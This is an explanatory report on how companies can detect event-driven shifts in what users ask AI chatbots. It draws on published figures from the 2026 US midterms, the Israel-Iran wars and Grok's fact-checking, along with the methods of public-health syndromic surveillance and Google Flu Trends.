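# Detecting event-driven shifts in what users ask deployed AI models

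## What it means for users' questions to shift with events

An event-driven shift is a change in what people ask an AI model, caused by something that happens in the world. The US midterm elections of November 2026 caused a large one in conversations with Claude, the AI model that Anthropic offers to the public as a chatbot. Elections and voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations in a one-week sample from before mid-October, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That is roughly ten times as high, and the timing of the election is enough to explain the rise.

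Claude is a deployed model, which means it runs in a product with real users. Its query mix is the share of its conversations that falls under each topic in a given period. An event can change that mix, as the midterms did. It can also change the risk within a single topic while the mix stays the same, and this also counts as an event-driven shift.

Elections are planned events, so a company knows the date and can prepare, while earthquakes and terrorist attacks are unplanned. In *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol*, Elliot, Hughes and colleagues (2024), who work in public health in England, similarly separate predictable "events", such as mass gatherings, from "incidents", in which a hazard appears unexpectedly. Some planned events still leave little time to prepare. *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)* describes how health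 departments prepared for the 2007 Super Bowl. The host county and the two teams' home counties adapted their monitoring software in the two weeks between learning which teams would play and the game itself. Unplanned events come without notice, so a system meant to detect the shift in users' questions must already be running.

### Three changes that one event can cause

After an event, a company may see more conversations in total, a larger share of conversations on one topic, or a larger share of harmful conversations within a topic (the conditional rate). The invented counts below show each change alone. The topic is voting, and a conversation is "harmful" if the user asked for something against the company's rules, such as a fake notice that a polling station has closed.

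| Day | All conversations | On voting | Share on voting | Harmful, on voting | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 0.2% |
| More conversations in total | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 0.2% |
| Larger share on voting | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% | 100 | 0.2% |
| Higher conditional rate | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 2% |

If the total number of conversations doubles and the share about voting stays the same, the number about voting doubles too. The company needs more computers and perhaps more reviewers, but the increase doesn't show that users have become more interested in voting. Someone who saw only the voting count might look for a political cause. A topic's count should therefore be divided by the total number of conversations.

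A larger share on voting is a reason to check whether the model's answers about voting are correct and up to date. There are ten times as many users asking about it, but they behave no worse than before. If the conditional rate rises, reviewers need to investigate by reading a sample of the harmful conversations and finding out whether they come from many people or from a few accounts working together. They also need to rule out the possibility that the software that labels conversations as harmful has started to mislabel them.

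The last two rows each contain 100 harmful conversations, so a team that tracked only that number could not tell a busy polling day from a disinformation campaign. Tracking only the conditional rate can hide an increase in harmful conversations. If there are 50,000 conversations about voting on polling day and 50 of them are harmful, the conditional rate has halved to 0.1% because so many ordinary voters have arrived, yet there are five times as many harmful conversations as on an ordinary day. Real events usually change several of these quantities at once, so a company needs to record them all.

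### Why an innocent surge still matters

Most people in a surge want help with something ordinary. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (freesystems) found that Americans use the model for political information rather than recommendations, and that they look for more of it near elections. Even those who do want a recommendation may be harmless. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter facing dozens of local contests, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude declined at first. Taylor was no threat to the election, but Anthropic would still have work to do if a few million people like her asked on the same day.

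Part of that work concerns outdated answers. A model's training data ends at a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and the events that prompt users' questions tend to happen later. France called snap elections in the summer of 2024, but Claude's training data ended that April. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that the model could not give the new timing. Anthropic responded by stating the cutoff more clearly in the model's standing instructions and in a banner shown to users. Web search can supply the missing information if the model runs a search. To test whether the model would search when asked about the 2026 midterms, Anthropic used more than 200 questions, each in three variations.

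Rare errors also reach more people when more people ask a question. If a model gives the wrong closing time for polling stations in one answer out of 1,000, it misleads five people when 5,000 ask and fifty when 50,000 ask. On election day, they have only hours to discover the mistake. Anthropic argued in 2024 that chatbots are less likely than social media to amplify falsehoods, because they talk to one user at a time and have no feed to spread them. That seems right for falsehoods that users bring with them, but it is less reassuring about the model's own mistakes, since the same model answers everyone who asks.

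Companies commonly use filters that score conversations for signs of harm, and engineers tune these filters on past conversations. When an event brings new names, slogans and slang, a filter may flag a frightened person who pastes in a threat to ask whether it is genuine, and miss a harmful request phrased in words that were not in use a week earlier. Software that reads only text can also miss details in images. Taylor's typed words showed that she was asking about voting, but the contests themselves were in the photograph, so such software could have filed her conversation under voting without identifying which contests it concerned.

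### What public health has already worked out

The problem of detecting a meaningful rise in noisy daily counts predates chatbots. Health departments have worked on it since the 1990s through syndromic surveillance, the daily or continuous monitoring of signs of illness that are available before a diagnosis. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, written by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists the usual data sources, which include symptoms patients report in emergency departments, ambulance logs, prescriptions, medicine sales, and absences from work or school.

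The first systems had modest aims. *New York City Syndromic Surveillance Systems* (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues) reports that the city set up its own in 1995 to detect diarrhoeal illness from contaminated water, and added ambulance calls in 1998. England's began as a pilot in one region, where staff copied weekly counts of "cold or flu" calls to a telephone helpline from a fax into a spreadsheet. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, health officials wanted to detect a deliberate release of disease within days, while its victims still appeared to have influenza. By May 2003 about 100 sites in the United States had started such systems, according to *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* (Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues, 2003). The method has since become routine, and 85% of US emergency departments now send in data, often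 within 24 hours of a visit, according to *About NSSP*, the CDC's description of the national programme.

*A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) describes the daily surveillance procedure used in Seattle and the surrounding county. Each morning, emergency departments send a record of the previous day's visits, including each patient's complaint in free text. A program searches the complaints for key words and assigns each visit to a syndrome, such as respiratory illness or asthma. Statistical software then checks whether any syndrome's daily count is unusually high. Most of this procedure also applies to chatbots, with conversations in place of complaints and topics in place of syndromes. The difficulties are also similar, because both kinds of count rise and fall with the day of the week and the season,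 and nearly everything counted is harmless.

These systems have been better at detecting widespread outbreaks than small or local ones. New York's ambulance data revealed widespread influenza epidemics two to three weeks before traditional surveillance did. But the city's systems also produced about two alerts a month per syndrome for local clusters, and when Heffernan and colleagues wrote, none of these had led to the early detection of a local outbreak. The anthrax epidemic of 2001, with 11 inhalational cases, was too small and scattered for the method to detect. Alert doctors and laboratory technicians found it, as they had found West Nile virus in 1999, according to *Biosurveillance*, a review of the field. Henning, of New York's health department, held that syndromic surveillance does not substitute for doctors who report unusual cases. Similarly, a chatbot company's daily counts will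 show a broad change in what the public asks, but probably not a dozen people planning something. To detect such a group, the company needs other means, such as user reports and reviewers who read individual conversations.

Counts can also provide reassurance. After a large explosion and fire at an English oil depot in 2005, smoke spread over parts of the south-east, and officials monitored helpline calls and visits to family doctors for breathing trouble. The data showed no sign of an effect on public health, and the team managing the incident could work on that basis. Similarly, a company may want to confirm the morning after an attack that harmful requests have not increased.

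### Where the comparison fails

When a model refuses a request, users try other words, another language or another company's model, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so. A fall in harmful requests on one topic may therefore mean only that the same people have changed their wording.

Changes to the product also matter. A new model, a lower price or a new button can alter the query mix overnight without any outside event, and a chatbot company can make several such changes in a year. Health departments have a similar problem, though their systems change more slowly. Elliot and colleagues count 13 versions of the English systems and their data suppliers in 25 years. When one national helpline replaced another in 2013, staff had to adjust their statistical baselines. Patients' habits also drifted over those years, which makes old and new figures hard to compare.

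The most serious difference is that no laboratory test can confirm a case. In 2001, blood cultures gave a presumptive identification of anthrax within about a day for eight of the 11 patients; the other three had already taken antibiotics and needed special tests. A company that suspects a rise in election manipulation can only have people, or another model, judge the conversations against a written policy, and two careful readers may disagree. The difference is a little smaller than this suggests, because a culture shows only whether one patient has anthrax. Buehler and colleagues write in the CDC framework that deciding whether a group of cases amounts to an outbreak is a judgement, which depends among other things on how severe the disease is and what anyone could do about it.

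### The vocabulary of alarms

A series is a daily or hourly count of questions, or the corresponding share, for one topic in one language or country, such as the number of questions about voting that US users ask in Spanish each day. Its baseline is the level to expect if nothing unusual is happening, say 400 on a Tuesday and fewer on a Sunday. An aberration is a departure from the baseline larger than chance would readily produce, so a Tuesday count of 900 would qualify but 415 would not. The alarm rule is the formula and threshold used to decide which counts are aberrations. Simple rules compare today with the average of the past week or so, while others use years of history.

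Four measures describe how well an alarm rule works. The false-alert rate is the share of ordinary days on which the rule fires on one series, so a rate of 1% means about one false alert every 100 ordinary days. Measuring it requires knowing which days were ordinary, and nobody knows this for certain. Jackson and colleagues report only an "alert rate" because their historical data surely contained real outbreaks, including some that no one had noticed. A company's old logs surely contain unnoticed events too.

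Sensitivity here means the share of real shifts that the rule catches. Some researchers define it differently. In *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) use "sensitivity" for the share of outbreak days that have an alarm, and call the chance of at least one alarm during an outbreak the "power of detection". If a rule raises an alarm on only one day of a ten-day outbreak, it has detected the outbreak, but its sensitivity in their sense is 10%.

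Timeliness is the time from the start of a real shift to the first alert. In the CDC framework, Buehler and colleagues measure a longer interval, from a person's exposure to the disease until health officials intervene, and divide it into stages, which helps show where delays occur. A fast alarm rule helps little if the counts arrive a day late or if nobody opens the alert until Monday.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be real. It depends on both the alert rule and how often real shifts occur. A rule with perfect sensitivity and a 1% false-alert rate, applied daily to one series for ten years, will produce about 36 false alerts. If a real shift happens once a year, the rule will also produce ten true alerts, so roughly one alert in five is real. If a real shift happens only once in the decade, about one alert in 37 is real. Buehler and colleagues accept that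 the positive predictive value of alerts for bioterrorism will stay near zero while attacks remain extremely rare.

Lowering the threshold catches more real shifts, and usually catches them sooner, but it also produces more false alerts. Better data or a better rule can improve one of these results without worsening another. The right threshold depends on the topic, because missing a shift in questions about bomb threats is more serious than missing one about football scores. It can also change with the level of threat or the number of reviewers. Even a perfect rule would detect only that a number is unusual. A rule that compares Election Day with an ordinary Tuesday, for example, will alert reviewers to a shift they could have predicted from the calendar.

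## How questions change around elections: the published figures

Anthropic published two accounts of the 2026 midterms, one three weeks before the vote and one a month after it. For the October account, it analysed a random sample of 250,000 US conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) gives the sample dates as 21 to 27 September. The December account covers Election Day, 3 November.

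In October, Anthropic counted a conversation as political if it touched on politics, public policy or social issues. This broad category includes conversations with people following the news, students researching public policy and anyone trying to work out how to use a government service. "Elections or voting" is a much narrower topic within it.

| Topic | 21–27 September | Election Day | Ratio |
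|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, in the broad sense | 5.75% | about 10% | 1.7 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | more than 5% | about 10 |
| Politics other than elections (by subtraction) | 5.24% | about 5% | about 1 |

The share of questions about elections rose tenfold, but politics as a whole did not quite double. Both gained a little over four percentage points (last row), so elections account for the whole increase in politics, within rounding. A team that tracked only "politics" would have seen a fairly modest rise on the biggest political day of the year, because that category also includes a large and steady number of policy homework and benefits questions.

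Random sampling error cannot explain a rise this large. In the September sample, 0.51% is about 1,275 conversations, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.03 percentage points. Even a sample of 10,000 conversations on Election Day would have given the 5% figure a margin of error below half a percentage point.

The choice of periods is a bigger worry. The September figure averages a whole week, while the November figure covers a single Tuesday. If people use Claude differently at weekends, the share on an ordinary Tuesday in September may have differed somewhat from the weekly average, though surely not by a factor of ten. Late September of an election year is also a poor baseline. Campaigns were running, and NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some Americans were already voting by 5 October. Compared with a week far from any election, the rise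 was probably more than tenfold.

### What people asked for

Most users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. In the September sample, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations. EconoTimes reports that this figure was the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval, so the sample probably contained no more than about 25 such requests, or 2% of the conversations about elections.

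The pattern was different further down the ballot. Anthropic reported in December that users asked far more often for help comparing or choosing between the options in judicial races and ballot measures. This is likely because these contests get little news coverage and voters often have no party label to go by. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for these races. If this explanation is right, requests for help deciding should be most common in states with long ballots, and a national average will understate the change there.

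It isn't always obvious which requests belong in this category. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates against criteria he chose. Johnson then said that he usually votes for Republicans, unless they belong to the Make America Great Again movement. Criteria this specific nearly settle some races, yet a user can supply them without asking whom to vote for. Labellers might disagree about whether the conversation is research or a request for a recommendation. The category contains only about 25 conversations, so a small change in its definition could double its size.

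### How much of it broke the rules

About 0.002% of the September conversations violated Anthropic's election policies, which is about five in a sample of 250,000. With so few violations, the true rate could plausibly be less than half or more than twice that figure.

Some of the five may not have been malicious. In 2024, Anthropic's policies prohibited promoting a candidate and soliciting contributions, as well as spreading misinformation and impersonating people. Anthropic found that most violations that year involved political campaigning. The violations may therefore include a volunteer's request for a fundraising letter for a school board candidate as well as an attempt to fake a notice from an election office.

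If all five conversations were about elections, the conditional rate (violations as a share of election conversations) was about 0.4%. In its December account, Anthropic wrote that misuse "remained rare", which is compatible with two quite different situations on Election Day. If the conditional rate stayed at 0.4% while election conversations rose to 5% of the total, violations would make up 0.02% of all conversations, or 200 in every million, ten times as many as in September. If instead all the extra users were ordinary voters, violations would stay at 20 in every million and the conditional rate would fall to 0.04%. Most people would call misuse rare in either case, but reviewers would have ten times as much work in the first.

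A random sample of this size is also poorly suited to detecting a change in misuse. If a company expects five violations in a weekly sample, it will find ten or more by chance about one week in 30, so it could not confidently tell a real doubling from random variation. For broad topics such as elections, the same sample is more than large enough.

### The spring primaries

Comparing September with November also can't separate the effect of the election from anything else that changed between those months, such as a new version of the model or a different mix of users. freesystems, a newsletter on AI and politics, avoided much of this problem in an August 2026 study of primary elections, in which voters choose the parties' candidates. US states hold their primaries on different dates, so the newsletter could compare states that voted in May with states that had yet to vote.

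The data came from the Anthropic Economic Index, a public dataset on how people use Claude. For each month and state, it gives the share of conversations primarily about each of nearly 1,200 topics. Anthropic publishes a figure only where there are enough conversations to protect users' privacy. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May 2026, and eight of them had enough political conversations to appear in the data for both April and May.

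In those eight states, the share of conversations about politics rose from about 0.4% in April to about 0.5% in May. In 22 states with later primaries, the share barely changed. The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. Anything that affected Claude's users across the country, such as national news or a product launch, should appear in both groups and cancel out. The remaining increase was about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%, which the study attributes to the primaries.

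The result rests on only eight states, so the study checked whether it could be a fluke. Some of the 22 comparison states voted in June, and their residents might already have been asking about candidates in May, but removing those states made little difference. Conversations about geopolitics, personal finance and news did not increase similarly. The study also repeated the calculation for 210 topics, and only two rose more than politics. If the primaries had no effect, and politics were no more erratic than other topics, politics would rank in the top three about one time in 70. This is fairly good evidence that the primaries had an effect, but weaker evidence of its exact size.

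The true effect may well be larger. Google searches for "primary election" were already climbing in the eight states in April, so the baseline month probably included some of the surge, which would make the rise look smaller. Anthropic's September week has the same problem, because people start asking about an election well before it happens.

Monthly averages make the increase look even smaller. If all the extra political conversations in May had come in the week of each state's primary, the share that week would have been more than 0.8%, about double the April level. If they had all come on a single day, that day's share would have been about 3.5%. The data can't show which is closer to the truth.

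The same arithmetic applies to November. If elections made up 0.51% of conversations on 29 days of the month and 5% on Election Day, the monthly average would be 0.66%. A tenfold rise on one day would therefore raise the monthly figure by less than a third. Interest on the surrounding days was presumably higher than in September, so the real average should be higher too. Even so, a company that looked only at monthly figures would miss most of the Election Day spike.

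In the study, taxes accounted for 0.34% of conversations in April, when most Americans must file their returns, and 0.14% in May. That drop is about twice as large as the effect of a primary. A routine deadline can change the mix of queries as much as an election, even though elections attract more attention from companies and journalists.

The study also made a forecast for November. Oregon had the highest primary turnout of the May states, about 37% of adults, and the largest increase in political conversations. Since 40% to 45% of adults usually vote in midterms, the study suggested that the whole country might see an increase like Oregon's, which would bring politics to about 0.7% of conversations. This method is crude, as the study acknowledges. In a small group of states, the largest increase is probably due in part to chance, and Oregon differs from other states in more than turnout.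 Anthropic's Election Day figures can't show whether the forecast was right, because they cover one day and use a much broader definition of politics.

### What people got back

The Economic Index also labels what Claude produced in each conversation. Nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation, compared with less than a fifth of other conversations. More than a fifth of political conversations produced an analysis or summary, compared with about 5% of others. Only 3% of political conversations produced advice or a recommendation.

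This agrees with Anthropic's finding that few people ask whom to vote for, but neither result independently confirms the other, because both come from Anthropic's data. They also measure different things. The 3% measures the model's output, and a model that declines to recommend candidates will produce few recommendations however often people ask for them. Anthropic's 0.01% measures users' requests, so it is the better guide to what users wanted.

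Government filings were an exception, with Claude preparing a document or taking some other action in about half of the conversations about them. A mistake in a filing can have consequences for the person who submits it, so a surge in these requests may deserve more attention than a larger surge in questions about the news.

### The 2024 presidential election

The figures from 2024 are less detailed. In an update published three days after the vote, OpenAI (2024) gave three counts for ChatGPT:

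- In the month before the election, about 1 million responses directed users to CanIVote.org, a site with official voting information.
- On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million responses told users who asked about results to check news sources such as the Associated Press.
- In the month before the election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of five politicians: Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz.

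These figures don't come with the total number of conversations, so they can't be converted into shares of all conversations, but they do suggest how quickly the questions change. The referrals to CanIVote.org averaged about 33,000 a day, and the messages about results averaged about a million a day. Different questions triggered the two messages, so the difference is not a thirtyfold rise in one topic. People ask how to vote until the polls close, and then they ask who won. A company that tracks "elections" as a single topic would see one long surge and miss that one kind of question had replaced another within a few hours.

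The image refusals are harder to interpret. OpenAI's rule covered images of real people in general, so the count includes jokes and birthday cards as well as attempts to deceive voters. The count shows that many people wanted pictures of the candidates, but not how many of them meant harm.

Anthropic's review of 2024 reports that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use across its products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US election. Usage increased noticeably in the week of the vote, 2 to 8 November. In about two-thirds of election-related conversations, users asked Claude to explain or analyse something, such as a political system or voting data. Over the year, the company took about 100 enforcement actions related to elections worldwide, ranging from warnings to bans for repeat offenders. That number depends on how thoroughly the company looked for violations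 as well as on how many people broke the rules.

The doubling in 2024 and the tenfold rise in 2026 were measured differently. The 2024 figures average over several weeks and include businesses that reach Claude through their own software, where questions about elections are probably less common. The 2026 figures cover only the consumer app, and their peak is a single day. These differences alone could account for much of the gap, though Americans may also now turn to chatbots far more when they vote.

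### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The way a topic is defined can affect its measured share as much as an event does. Politics made up about 0.5% of US conversations in the freesystems study and 5.75% in Anthropic's September sample. Most of that gap surely comes from the definitions, because the study counted only conversations primarily about politics, while Anthropic counted any that touched on politics, policy or social issues. Comparing the study's spring figure with Anthropic's Election Day figure would suggest a twentyfold rise in political conversations, but under a consistent definition their share less than doubled. A company can make the same mistake with its own data if it changes a topic's definition halfway through a campaign.

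All these shares also count conversations rather than people. A voter who opens a new chat for each of 20 contests counts 20 times, while Johnson's hours with ChatGPT might count once. A rise in the share on Election Day could therefore mean that more people were asking, or that the same people were asking more often. The difference matters for judging how many voters a wrong answer might reach, though it may not matter much for planning how many reviewers to employ.

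Outsiders see only the data that companies choose to release, which is usually not detailed enough to study a surge. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that it now samples conversations for its Economic Index often enough to see hourly patterns, but it shares the detailed breakdowns by month. Privacy is a good reason for some of this caution, but it also leaves gaps in the data. Three of the 11 states with May primaries dropped out of the freesystems study because they had too few political conversations to report. Google's ATLAS report covers the use of its Gemini models. According to freesystems, its categories are too broad to isolate political uses, although it shows people getting help with taxes and local licences.

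Anthropic has given some researchers closer access, letting groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 with a tool designed to protect users' privacy. The groups set their own research questions, and the contracts limited Anthropic's review to privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules. A similar arrangement could make an election study much more credible, since a company has an interest in reporting that misuse was rare. For the midterms, the most useful addition would be daily or hourly figures for a few fixed topics, along with the total number of conversations.

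The companies probably have such data internally. OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center for the midterms and planned to keep it active until the count was complete, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). A team that watches for misuse during an election needs current figures of some kind.

The American figures may also be a poor guide to other countries. A US voter can face dozens of contests on one ballot, including judges and ballot measures, which people most often asked Claude to help them decide. A British voter in a general election chooses one local candidate. British voters may ask just as many questions about the parties and the result, but they have less reason to photograph the ballot and ask a chatbot for help. A company preparing for an election abroad would do better to start from its own records of a previous vote in that country, if it has any, than to assume that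 the share will rise tenfold.

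## How questions change in disasters and other unannounced crises

Israel attacked nuclear sites in Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a 12-day war. To make sense of it, users of the social network X could tag Grok, xAI's AI model, under any post and get a public answer, usually within minutes. They had only been able to do this since March. Researchers can count these exchanges because they are public, and most of the public evidence on how people use chatbots in a crisis comes from them.

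DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examines about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. An AI classifier marked nearly 130,000 of them (29%) as related to the conflict. Almost half of these were about verification, such as whether a video of an explosion was genuine.

DFRLab didn't measure an ordinary week for comparison. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) provides the nearest baseline, a random sample of 169,137 requests to Grok between 7 March and 28 May 2025. War came up in 9.5% of those exchanges, so its share roughly tripled in June. The baseline covers every war that users asked about, while DFRLab counted only one, so questions about Israel and Iran probably rose much more than threefold.

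People turned to Grok quickly when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, mentions of Grok on X reached 1.8 million that day, about 42% above the daily average of 1.27 million. Those figures include mentions on any subject. X itself had its busiest day ever on 1 March and beat that record on 2 March.

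The other count covers less but rose much faster. ASL19, the organisation behind the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh, counted how often Grok cited Factnameh in its replies. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) gives three mentions on 27 February, 147 on the first day of the war and 214 on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April the total was 560, so nearly two-thirds of the citations came in two days. Grok can cite a fact-check only after Factnameh publishes it, so users' questions may have peaked before the citations did. Daily counts can't show the hour of the peak, but a company that checked its figures once a week would have noticed the surge after most of it had passed.

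### How often the answers were wrong

An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views in June 2025. Users tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. Its answers sometimes changed within the same minute. At first, 31% of its answers said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. A community note, which is a correction written and rated by volunteers on X, then appeared on the video. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake.

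The 31% is an error rate for one video, which DFRLab examined because it had gone viral. Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, consistently saying in more than 170 replies that it couldn't verify the claim. In a broader test on 188 posts from 2025, Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, close to the 59.3% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

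Chatbots can do well on fresh news when good reporting exists. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, each drawn from a BBC story of the same day. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. Three conditions made them worse, and all three are common in a crisis:

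- Without web search, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.
- In Hindi, average accuracy was 79%, against 89% to 91% in the other languages.
- When a question contained a subtle false premise, models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%.

In the first hours after an attack, a search may find little, so even a model that can search may do about as badly as one that can't. Frightened people also repeat rumours in their questions. Suzgun and colleagues tested ordinary news from an outlet that search engines index well, and newer models have appeared since, so the exact figures won't apply to a war or an earthquake today.

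Accurate reports can mislead a model too. Grok judged that a fake video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv was real because CBS News and CNN were correctly reporting Iranian strikes on the city. In March 2026 it made the opposite mistake, telling users that a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran showed a 2017 California wildfire. RTÉ reports that it stuck to this answer even after X's head of product told it to reconsider.

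### What public posts leave out

Other people can read the questions that users ask Grok in public threads. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, analysed more than 180,000 of these threads and found that users often call on the model to settle political arguments. In a sample of 47,899 requests to check a post, from January and February 2026, an AI classifier judged 24.4% to be rhetorical or to contain no question. Some of those users were just mocking the person who had posted.

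Requests for fact-checks appear to be less common in private conversations. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of Americans shared with researchers, from July 2025 to June 2026. Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of the political ones. Asking a chatbot to support its own answer differs from asking it about a stranger's post, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a company shouldn't expect fact-check requests to make up half of its private conversations about a war.

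Some conversations with AI models will be closer to Roxana's. She was a 31-year-old shop manager living alone in Tehran during the 2025 war. Her boyfriend was out of reach on a military base, and her psychotherapist had fled the city. She asked ChatGPT, "can you give me a specific time when this is going to end?" (Michigan Public, 2025). Few people would ask that in a public comment on someone else's post.

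Nobody outside the companies knows how common such conversations are. Chatbot makers had not shared data on how often people ask about current events, according to MPR News (2025), and the usage figures OpenAI now publishes are monthly. The Rutgers panel is more promising because its public charts show each subject's weekly share, and its twelve months include the 2026 war. The project summarizes its results as "politics follows the news", though a weekly average will still flatten a two-day surge.

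### What search engines show

Search engine data is the nearest substitute for the missing private data. People search alone, and Google has published the daily relative popularity of search terms for many years. But search data may understate how much distress reaches a chatbot. In *The Times They Are A-Changin'*, Bhuiya, Ali and colleagues (2026) classified the questions in Google's yearly lists of trending searches and found that 1.78% concerned mental health, a smaller proportion than researchers have found in chatbot logs.

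The best-known study of a sensitive topic, *Internet Searches for Suicide Following the Release of 13 Reasons Why* (John Ayers and colleagues, 2017), examined US Google searches after Netflix released the drama series about a teenager's suicide on 31 March 2017. The researchers took searches containing the word "suicide" and excluded those about the film *Suicide Squad*. They fitted a statistical model to the searches from mid-January to 30 March, used it to forecast searches in the days after the release, and compared the forecast with the actual searches.

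Over the next 19 days, searches were 19% above the forecast, or 900,000 to 1.5 million extra searches. The excess was statistically clear on 12 of the 19 days and largest, at 44%, on the last day. The researchers stopped there because Aaron Hernandez, an American football player, killed himself the next day, and his death would also have affected searches. The excess lasted at least 19 days, and nobody knows how much longer it would have continued.

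After the release of a teen drama, searches for ways to end one's life rose by 26%, and searches for a suicide hotline number rose by 21%. A company that counted only the overall topic would see a single increase and miss that the people behind it need different answers. A 19% rise in one topic is also harder to detect than the tenfold rise in election questions on a polling day, because many differences between weekdays and weekends are at least as large. The drama's release date was public, so this was technically a planned event, but few safety teams would have been tracking it.

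The rise in searches is much better established than any rise in harm, and researchers disagree about whether the series caused deaths. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues (2019) estimated that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 was about 29% higher than expected in April 2017. Daniel Romer (2020) reanalysed the data and found that the April increase among boys, who accounted for most of the effect, was no larger than the increase in March, before the series came out.

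In other crises, searches did accompany action. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, Americans bought about 3 million more guns than expected over the following five months. In *Firearms and accidental deaths*, Phillip Levine and Robin McKnight (2017) used sales records and Google searches about buying and cleaning guns to show that more people were handling them. They estimated that about 60 additional people died in gun accidents, a third of them children. Most of the people searching had no wish to hurt anyone, so filters for malicious requests would have flagged few of their searches.

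An epidemic can also create demand for something that hardly anyone had asked about. In March 2020, Elon Musk and then President Trump promoted two malaria drugs as treatments for COVID-19. *Internet Searches for Unproven COVID-19 Therapies in the United States* (Michael Liu and colleagues, 2020) again compared searches with a forecast. Searches for buying chloroquine were 442% above the expected level, and those for buying hydroxychloroquine were 1,389% above. These percentages are so large partly because the baseline was tiny, but they also show that a crisis can make an obscure topic important within days, before anyone has thought to track it separately.

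### A steady number of people already at risk

Distress caused by a crisis adds to the distress users already express in ordinary weeks. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and so rare that small changes in method can alter the estimate considerably.

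Suppose a widely reported death raised this number by 19%, as the television series did for searches. The share of users would rise from 0.15% to about 0.18%, which would be hard to see on a chart but would mean some 230,000 more people in one week. As with election misuse, a small sample would miss the change. A sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 such people in a normal week and 18 in the week after the death. In a sample of a million, the numbers would be 1,500 and 1,785, a clear difference. A company that wants to notice such a shift needs to run its classifier on a very large share of conversations.

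The 19% is only an illustration, because many people who search for "suicide" after watching a series are curious or worried about someone else. But widely reported suicides can raise the risk of suicide. David Fink and colleagues (2018) found about 10% more suicides than expected in the United States in the five months from August 2014, when the actor Robin Williams died. A surge in questions after such a death may therefore include more people at risk as well as more people who are curious.

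### Google Flu Trends: when questions stop tracking need

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was an instructive attempt to infer need from questions. It estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. According to *FluBreaks* (Pervaiz, Pervaiz and colleagues, 2012), Google compared the 50 million most common US searches with the CDC's past figures on flu-like illness and kept 45 search terms that rose and fell with them. Search data were available the next day, while the CDC needed up to two weeks to collect reports from doctors.

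The estimates followed the CDC's figures closely at first. They were too low when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season, and Google revised the model that autumn. Later they were too high. David Lazer and colleagues write in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that in the winter of 2012–13 Flu Trends predicted more than double the share of doctor visits that the CDC reported, and that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

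Google said the errors arose because alarming news coverage of flu that winter had led healthy people to search for symptoms and remedies. Lazer and colleagues replied that the errors had begun more than a year before that coverage, and that the model had not failed comparably during earlier scares, including the 2005–06 bird flu scare. They suspected that changes to Google's own product were responsible. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional related searches, and in early 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone with a cold might then click on "flu", and the system would record another search about flu.

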